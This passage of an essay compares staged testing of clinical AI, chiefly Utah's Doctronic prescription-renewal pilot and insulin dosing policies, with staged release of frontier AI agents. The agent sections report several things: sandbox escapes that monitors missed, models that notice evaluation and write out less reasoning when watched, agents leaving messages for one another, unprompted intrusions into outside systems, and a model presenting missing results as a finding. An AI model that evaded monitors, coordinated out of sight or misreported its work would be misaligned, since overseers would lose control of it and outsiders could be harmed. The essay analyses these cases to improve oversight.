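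The agreement requires physicians to review every case in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only a 10% sample. Over 1,000 renewals, full review has a 55% chance of finding an error of this kind, and a 10% sample has an 8% chance.

The original threshold for leaving the first phase was also weak because it counted 250 patients across all 192 drugs. That is an average of 1.3 patients per drug, and common blood-pressure tablets could account for most of them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once it has reached 250 prescriptions and the office agrees. This protects people on less common drugs much better, although an error that affects one in 1,000 renewals within a group still has only a 22% chance of appearing in that group's first 250 prescriptions.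 The state also removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

The agreement lists what the company must measure at each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the chatbot, but sets no pass mark. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a later Utah pilot does set one. Legion Health's chatbot must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000. It can have at most four disagreements in the first batch. By chance, a system whose true rate of agreement is 97% would still pass that batch about 13% of the time, and one at 99% would fail it about 11% of the time.

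### What the first results measure

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the pilot's first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal for 97% of the recommendations.

Agreement rose from 91% to 97% partly because only disputed cases went to a second physician, whose opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. A fairer test would also send a random share of the undisputed renewals to a second physician. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the state has begun an independent evaluation.

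Physicians also based their judgements on the information the chatbot had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom and the patient didn't mention it, the reviewer had no way to know. Access to the patient's health record would help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require it for the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, later lists better requirements for health records among the pilot's improvements. According to the slides, physicians agreed with the chatbot about as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about routine cases, but a rare, dangerous error could go unnoticed among ordinary differences of opinion. With 91% agreement, 250 recommendations would produce about 22 disagreements, one of which might be a serious error. Reviewers therefore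 need to grade each disagreement by how much harm it could cause, as they have done in this pilot.

Physicians considered the chatbot overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it did not recommend renewal. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it did, the cases already reviewed would be evidence about an earlier version, and the extra approvals would go to patients that version had refused. Physicians should therefore review a new first batch of those cases before the tuned version acts alone.

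After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Reviewers had rated the potential harm in disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the chatbot found some vulnerabilities, though the office judged harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Because the pilot has no randomised comparison group, it will be hard to show whether patients do better or worse than with ordinary renewals. Ordinary care may be easy to match, since clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, according to Doctronic's proposal. Patients who can't get a renewal may also be harmed by going without the drug.

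### Physicians' objections and the replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that agreement between the chatbot and its reviewers does not by itself show that the chatbot is safe to use independently.

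The state declined the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, also defended the pilot in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), citing its defined safeguards and physicians' continued involvement.

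The state's reply is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it does less to address the board's main concern, which is what happens when physicians no longer approve each renewal. The board also weakens its argument by comparing the chatbot with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get now.

Critics have also questioned the pre-launch evidence. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, found it limited, according to TechRepublic, but called the pilot's safeguards meaningful. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study, co-written by both of the company's founders, in which the chatbot's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a long-standing drug has become unsafe.

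Responsibility for mistakes is also disputed. The state requires a licensed physician's name on every prescription, and patients keep their right to sue. But the agreement protects physicians from state discipline if their only role in a renewal was as the named prescriber. In the later phases, the named physician may therefore not have seen the case before the drug was issued.

In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported in July that none of the five people overseeing the programme was a doctor and that the company expected to move to fully automatic refills soon. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. The pilot was still in its first phase that summer, and its initial term ended in October 2026. Any extension required a new decision by the state, which does not appear to have announced one by early December.

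### What changes after release

A system can become less safe without any change to its software. A hospital may open a kidney unit, which brings in more patients who clear insulin slowly, or buy glucose meters that read slightly lower than the old ones. A new guideline can make a recommendation wrong even if the patients and equipment stay the same. Zhao notes that users may also learn to anticipate a system. For example, a nurse who expects a program to suggest more fluid might prepare it before anyone has examined the patient. In Utah, where Pavelle says many people return to renew a second or third drug, some could learn which answers lead to approval.

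Hospitals have little tested guidance on how to detect such changes. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found only 39 publications that described specific methods, and only nine of those reported clinical testing or use. Some methods compare the system's output with what later happened to patients. Others track changes in the inputs or outputs, which is faster because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. However, inputs can shift without performance falling, and a new guideline may go undetected because it need not change the inputs.

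### When a system's decisions enter its own records

A predictor can look worse when staff use it successfully. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody acted. Staff treat them early and prevent 15 of the cases. The records then show sepsis in 15% of flagged patients instead of 30%, so the model's accuracy appears to have halved. If developers retrain the model on these records without accounting for the early treatment, it may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

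Once a treatment policy is in use, new patient records mostly contain the policy's choices. In an invented example, clinicians used to vary the insulin dose among 1,000 similar patients. A policy then starts recommending 10 units, and they accept its advice 95% of the time.

| Dose | Patients before release | Patients after release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 300 | 25 |
| 10 units | 400 | 950 |
| 12 units | 300 | 25 |

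If 8 units later becomes the better dose, perhaps because more patients have kidney disease, only the data from 25 patients can show it. Those patients are also a poor comparison group, because clinicians had some reason to reject the advice, such as that a patient was barely eating. Release has therefore reduced the overlap that off-policy evaluation needs and made confounding worse.

If developers retrained iNCDSS, the Shanghai insulin program, to imitate prescriptions from wards where doctors adopt nearly all its doses, it would largely be learning from its own output. Its measured agreement with doctors would be high even if it repeated a mistake, because the recorded doses would contain the same mistake.

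Developers can limit these problems by recording what the system recommended, what the clinician had planned beforehand and who made the final decision. They can also keep a small comparison group under ordinary care. With consent and ethical approval, they could choose at random between doses that seem equally reasonable, which would preserve some variation in the records.

Doctronic proposes feeding clinical outcomes back into training, but those outcomes are likely to be incomplete. The company must report harm it becomes aware of, but someone who has a bad reaction may go to another clinic and never return to the chatbot. Training only on outcomes from people who return would make renewals look safer than they are.

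### What to monitor and when to step back

Zhao recommends tracking the system's actions, overrides, data quality, and outcomes in different patient groups. Each measure can miss a problem that another would reveal.

| Measure | What a change may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unusual inputs | New equipment, a broken data feed or different patients | A new guideline may leave the inputs unchanged |
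| Doses given | A software fault or sicker patients | Increases in one group can cancel decreases in another |
| Overrides | More errors, or less trust in the system | Clinicians may have stopped checking |
| Outcomes by group | Harm to patients | Serious harm is rare, and small groups take longest to assess |

A rise in the share of recommendations that clinicians override can give an early warning, often long before a rise in a rare harm could be detected. If clinicians normally reject 10% of 1,000 monthly recommendations, chance alone would seldom move that rate by more than about 2 percentage points, so a rise to 14% deserves investigation within the month. In a group of only 50 patients a month, the rate could easily vary by 8 points by chance, so staff should review individual cases from small patient groups instead of waiting for a clear trend.

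Some events should limit a system's authority before anyone has established the cause. In Utah's newer pilots, where AI can recommend a first treatment for conditions such as mild acne, companies must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours. Once a company reports one, physicians must go back to reviewing every case. The original Doctronic agreement relies more on monthly reports and the state's power to end the pilot.

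How much of a system's authority a hospital should withdraw depends on what has changed. A new software version can run in silent mode beside the old one. For a new group of patients, clinicians should go back to approving each decision. If outcomes have worsened and nobody knows why, the hospital should suspend the system or compare it with ordinary care in a randomised trial. The hospital also needs enough staff to take the work back. If a service handles 3,000 renewals a month and each review takes five minutes, physicians would need 250 hours a month to review them all.

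### Rules in the United States and Europe

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. That leaves Utah as the pilot's main supervisor, but it does not mean that the FDA has found the chatbot safe.

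Federal rules for medical devices depend partly on who makes the decision. Congress excluded some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. An automatic insulin pump can't qualify, nor can software that advises patients directly. The exclusion doesn't require professionals to carry out the review, and physicians in the mannequin study paid the explanations little extra attention when the advice was dangerous.

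A trial of an unapproved device that poses a significant risk needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board, while a trial of a lower-risk device usually needs only the board's approval. Since late 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. These plans suit a system that is regularly retrained and checked with fixed tests better than one that changes in ways nobody foresaw.

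The European Union has no equivalent exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under its medical device rules, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs assessment by an outside body, and it falls into the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis dosing adviser would probably fall into that class even if a doctor approved every dose. The EU's AI Act will also let developers make changes without a new assessment if they specified those changes in the original one, but the Act's requirements for medical devices do not yet apply.

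## What the clinical stages suggest for releasing frontier AI agents

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. An *agent* is a program that uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code, searching the web and sending messages. Like a treatment policy, an agent chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Developers also test agents in stages before public release, and they face many of the problems that arise with dosing policies, as well as several that medicine has not faced.

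### How OpenAI moves a model towards release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, gives the details.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated computing environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | On employees' real work, outside isolation | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
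| Public release | For outside people and organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

*Alignment* here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm, so during research it relies mainly on containment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Before staff use the model, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replays logs from Codex, its coding tool, to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, it runs more tests, reviews the monitoring alerts from staff use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

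The reviews depend partly on capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company doesn't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then makes a recommendation that the company's leaders can accept or reject. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards.

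These thresholds work as stage gates, but they are looser than those in a good clinical trial. The Shanghai insulin trial had a noninferiority margin of 6 percentage points, fixed in advance, whereas "sufficiently" leaves the decision to a company that profits from release. OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check its work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

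OpenAI also wants to write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Other dangerous industries already require them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, making the arguments harder to establish than in aviation or nuclear power.

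Other AI companies use similar thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Both companies have since revised their rules.

| Clinical stage | Nearest counterpart for agents | Main difference |
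|---|---|---|
| Estimation from past records | Benchmarks | The agent performs the task, so testers see the result |
| Silent mode | Replay of logged tasks | Testers can often reset the software and let the agent finish |
| Advice to clinicians | Approval of actions by a person or a second model | An agent takes far more actions than a person can check |
| Early trials | Staff use and release to vetted users | The first users may give the agent the most sensitive access |

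### Benchmarks and real work

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. Because the agent does the tasks itself, testers don't have to estimate what would have happened if it had acted, as they do when they test a dosing policy on past patient records. The uncertainty is whether the tasks resemble the work people will give the agent.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch also gave both models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Both models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Within weeks both companies released successors, which again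 roughly tied on the index, but OpenAI's model scored 17 points lower than Anthropic's on Epoch's own tasks (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

So models with nearly equal index scores performed equally in one round and very differently in the next. The gap might be smaller elsewhere, because the real-work tasks come from a single organisation and hand grading has its own errors. Still, a company that used the index to choose between the two newer models would have had no warning of the gap.

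A score of 65% also does not mean that two-thirds of the work is ready to use. Hong and colleagues would have sent every task back for correction. As with insulin doses, an average can hide the most serious error. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

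There is also no agreement on what to measure. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, chosen because they expect AI to affect those fields most. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, but it ranked behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's real-work test. Both results could be right, since the tasks differ. Two insulin trials would at least both report time in range, so a reader could compare them, whereas the developer of a new agent can choose which of many benchmarks to report after seeing the scores.

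Epoch's way of giving work to a model is closer to good clinical practice. It dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. It now partly automates that step, but it did not hand over the rest of its graphic design at the same time. Utah eventually applied the same principle to prescriptions by letting each group of medicines advance separately.

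### Replaying logged tasks

A replay resembles silent mode because the new model works on real requests and nobody relies on its output. But a silent run can't show what would happen after a dosing policy first disagrees with the clinician, while a replay often can test an agent's whole course of action, because software can often be copied. Testers can restore a program to the state it was in when an engineer asked for a change, let the new agent make the whole change, and check whether the program works.

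This doesn't work when the task involves something testers can't copy. Suppose an earlier agent in the log asked a manager whether it could delete some old files, and the manager refused. If the new agent asks a different question, the log has no reply to it. Testers have to invent one, perhaps by having a second model play the manager, and the result then depends on how realistic the invented reply is, just as results from a simulated patient depend on its equations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulation of this general kind alongside fixed tests, monitoring and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

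Logged requests also reflect what people thought the older model could do. Users will probably give a better agent longer tasks and check less of its work, and neither change will appear in the older model's logs.

### Who approves the actions

OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to run Auto-Review, which assesses actions that look risky and sends them back to the user. Users are alerted only to those actions, so they can't stop a dangerous one that Auto-Review has classed as routine.

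Having a person approve every action is seldom practical. Physicians in the mannequin study stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but each had only six patients. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each agent took 100 actions and a person spent ten seconds on each action, checking them all would take almost 2,800 hours. Developers therefore often use another AI model as a *monitor*, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

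The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how often monitors succeed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In one experiment, agents tried to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, 45% of the escapes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 actually attempted from the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

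That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to take part, so the model got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the newest model it tested had a lower rate, 32%. The monitor also caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. The experiment therefore doesn't predict how often such failures will happen in use. It does show that a monitor's success rate can fall when the model it watches improves, so a laboratory has to measure that rate again for each new model.

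Reading an agent's reasoning helps less than it used to, because an agent can now do more of its planning without writing it down. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

A monitor built from a similar model may misjudge the same cases as the agent. If so, it protects people much less than its average accuracy suggests. Laboratories can test for this by planting harmful actions, including subtle ones, as researchers did with harmful doses.

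### Staff use and limited release

Staff use resembles an early drug trial in that a small group tries the product under close observation. Early drug trials usually begin with low doses, however, while OpenAI's staff give a new model access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Fewer people are involved than after a public release, but the worst possible accident may be no less severe. An early stage that followed the clinical pattern would restrict what the agent can do as well as who can use it.

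OpenAI also offers some capabilities only to vetted users. Daybreak is for people who defend computer systems, and Rosalind is for life scientists. This is mainly to keep the tools away from attackers, but experts are also more likely to notice mistakes. Good results among experts are therefore weak evidence of how the public would fare, much as iNCDSS's success on diabetes wards is weak evidence of how it would work for patients with kidney failure.

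A company could learn more from staff use by randomly choosing which teams get the new agent and which keep the old one for a month, then comparing the errors that reach finished work. Randomising individuals would be less reliable, because colleagues share code and one person's agent may affect another's work.

### A model that considers whether it is in a test

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. A dosing policy doesn't consider whether it is being tested, and given the same inputs, it returns the same dose in a silent run as at the bedside.

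A model may consider the possibility without believing it, and may behave as usual even if it does believe it. But there is some evidence that observation can affect behavior. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote out much less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test can look much safer in testing than it is in use. As an invented example, suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 of 1,000 tasks when it suspects a test and in 20 of 1,000 when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96% of tests and in 10% of real tasks. Testers would measure a rate of about 1.8 in 1,000, while the rate in use would be about 18 in 1,000. A larger test wouldn't fix this, because it would only estimate the test rate more precisely.

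Patients in a trial may behave differently if they know which treatment they are getting, and blinding partly prevents this. For agents, the equivalent is a test they can't distinguish from ordinary work. Replayed tasks are closer to this than artificial ones, but testers would still have to check whether agents can tell they are being tested. Testers should also give more weight to behaviour in monitored real use than a hospital would need to.

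### Failures that spread

A run of 3,000 cases without an accident makes a risk above 1 in 1,000 unlikely only if the cases are independent. A busy agent could complete 3,000 tasks in a day, so the difficulty is ensuring that the cases are independent.

Copies of one model share its faults, and agents that work together can also influence one another. 日本時事新聞 reports that in an OpenAI test in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be separate left messages for one another. If one agent in a team takes a forbidden shortcut and the others see it accepted, they may take it too. A reviewer who corrects each case as it appears might not stop the shortcut from spreading.

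The formula for trials that randomise wards shows roughly how much this weakens the evidence. If the correlation between agents in a network of 256 were 0.3 (both figures are invented), the multiplier would be 1 + 255 × 0.3, or 77.5, and the 256 agents would provide about as much information as three independent ones. Testers should therefore run many separate groups and count each group, rather than each agent, as one observation. The groups also need to be as large as those in real use, because a fault that spreads may never appear in a group of two.

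### When the test itself does harm

In medicine, the risk of harm starts when a clinician first sees the program's output, but with agents it can start during training. In OpenAI's July test of cybersecurity skills, models with reduced safeguards broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

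AISI had a similar failure. In a few runs of a July test, agents went well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered the tests' design. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

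On September 20, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. It can now cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that would have saved little time in September, when most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The more important change is that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is the kind of stopping rule that a clinical trial's monitoring board agrees on in advance.

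Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concludes in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable, misaligned model could do harm in training or internal tests. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also finds that risks now appear earlier, during development. Rules do not yet fully cover these earlier stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for example, applies to the company's released models but only in some cases to internal use.

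### Open-ended actions and short-lived models

Designers can cap an insulin pump's dose because it is a single number, but nobody can list everything an AI agent with a computer might do. The closest equivalent to a dose cap is a limit on the files, tools and networks the agent can reach, which works even for actions nobody foresaw. Permitted steps can still add up to harm, as repeated small doses can, so the limits also have to cover totals, such as the amount of data an agent can send in a day.

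A harder problem is that a model's successor can arrive before a long study of the model ends. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), and by November 26 Kan and colleagues had published results for its successor. In the NICE-SUGAR trial, the extra deaths under tight glucose control became clear only at 90 days. Even if every user had enrolled on the day of release, a study of Astra with the same follow-up would not have ended until December 2. Outside testers have less time still. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often share one connection with strict usage limits, and their access depends on the goodwill of the company they are testing.

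Researchers can avoid part of this by testing an arrangement that outlasts any one model. For example, a trial could compare teams whose agents need approval before changing shared files with teams whose agents don't. To test the models themselves, researchers need a rule about which evidence carries over from one version to the next. They could base it on the plans that let manufacturers make specified changes to approved medical devices. After a minor update, they could retest the model on a fixed set of replayed tasks, while a large gain in capability would send it back to the first stage.

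| Practice from medicine | Does it transfer to agents? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rules agreed in advance | Directly | They don't depend on knowing the cause |
| Authority granted one type of task at a time | Directly | A model can be ready for one task and fail at another |
| Distrust of a small first batch without errors | Directly | Rare failures are as easy to miss |
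| Silent mode | With changes | Rerun whole tasks in copied software, and treat simulated people with caution |
| Approval by a person | With changes | Keep it for the few most consequential actions, and test the monitor that selects them |
| Randomised trials | With changes | Randomise teams, and compare arrangements that will outlast the model |
| Offline testing as a harmless stage | No | Agents have harmed outsiders during tests |
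| Behaviour in tests as a fair sample of behaviour in use | No | The model may recognise the test |
| Each case counted as independent | No | Agents can influence one another and share the same faults |

### Approval before release, or learning from release

Several writers have proposed that AI should need approval, as drugs do. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) suggested a federal agency for this, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons for large AI models from the US Food and Drug Administration. Their best argument is that requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to produce the evidence while only a few people are exposed. Otherwise, a company racing its competitors can release first and leave others to discover the harm, which is most serious when the harm is irreversible.

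Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that the drug approval process would suit AI without large changes. A drug has a stated use and a fixed composition, so a regulator knows what a trial tested. An AI product is harder to define because one model can be part of thousands of services. Many of the possible harms are also unknown, and risks may pass from one system to another.

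According to Axios, some evaluators want a narrower change, in which outsiders would test a model during its training and not just before its public release. That would cover the period when Hobbhahn thinks the danger lies, and could give testers more than the few days some now have. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks earlier testing would help but would not solve the underlying problem, because it is hard to contain a system much smarter than the people containing it.

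Large companies can also afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones, so strict rules could protect the companies that already lead. A requirement that applied only to the most capable models would avoid much of this problem.

The opposing case is that developers can learn things from gradual public release that they can't learn in a laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) for releasing a series of increasingly capable systems, so that society could adapt and developers could learn from experience. Recent evidence strengthens this argument. If a model recognises tests, and if benchmarks miss a 17-point gap in real work, then long testing before release may mostly make developers confident in misleading results. Medicine has similar examples, such as the pump app that was found to drain batteries only once it was in wide use.

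But a company learns from a release only what somebody records. If it doesn't find out what happened to the people affected, or has no comparison group, it can serve millions of users and learn little about harm. OpenAI itself supports evaluation by public bodies before deployment, rather than relying on release alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible cyber capabilities as signs of growing risk, and the company paused some training for two weeks that August.

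The difference between insulin and sepsis suggests where the case for gradual release or for requiring evidence beforehand is stronger. Learned insulin policies reached trials first partly because a bad dose shows up within hours and staff can usually correct it. Gradual release makes sense for agents whose errors can also be found and corrected quickly, such as those editing code that engineers can test and restore. The argument for requiring evidence beforehand is much stronger for an agent that can move money, operate infrastructure or attack computer systems, because its first serious error may be impossible to undo. For the most capable models, that requirement would have to apply before staff use and during training, because the incidents of July and September happened before any public release.
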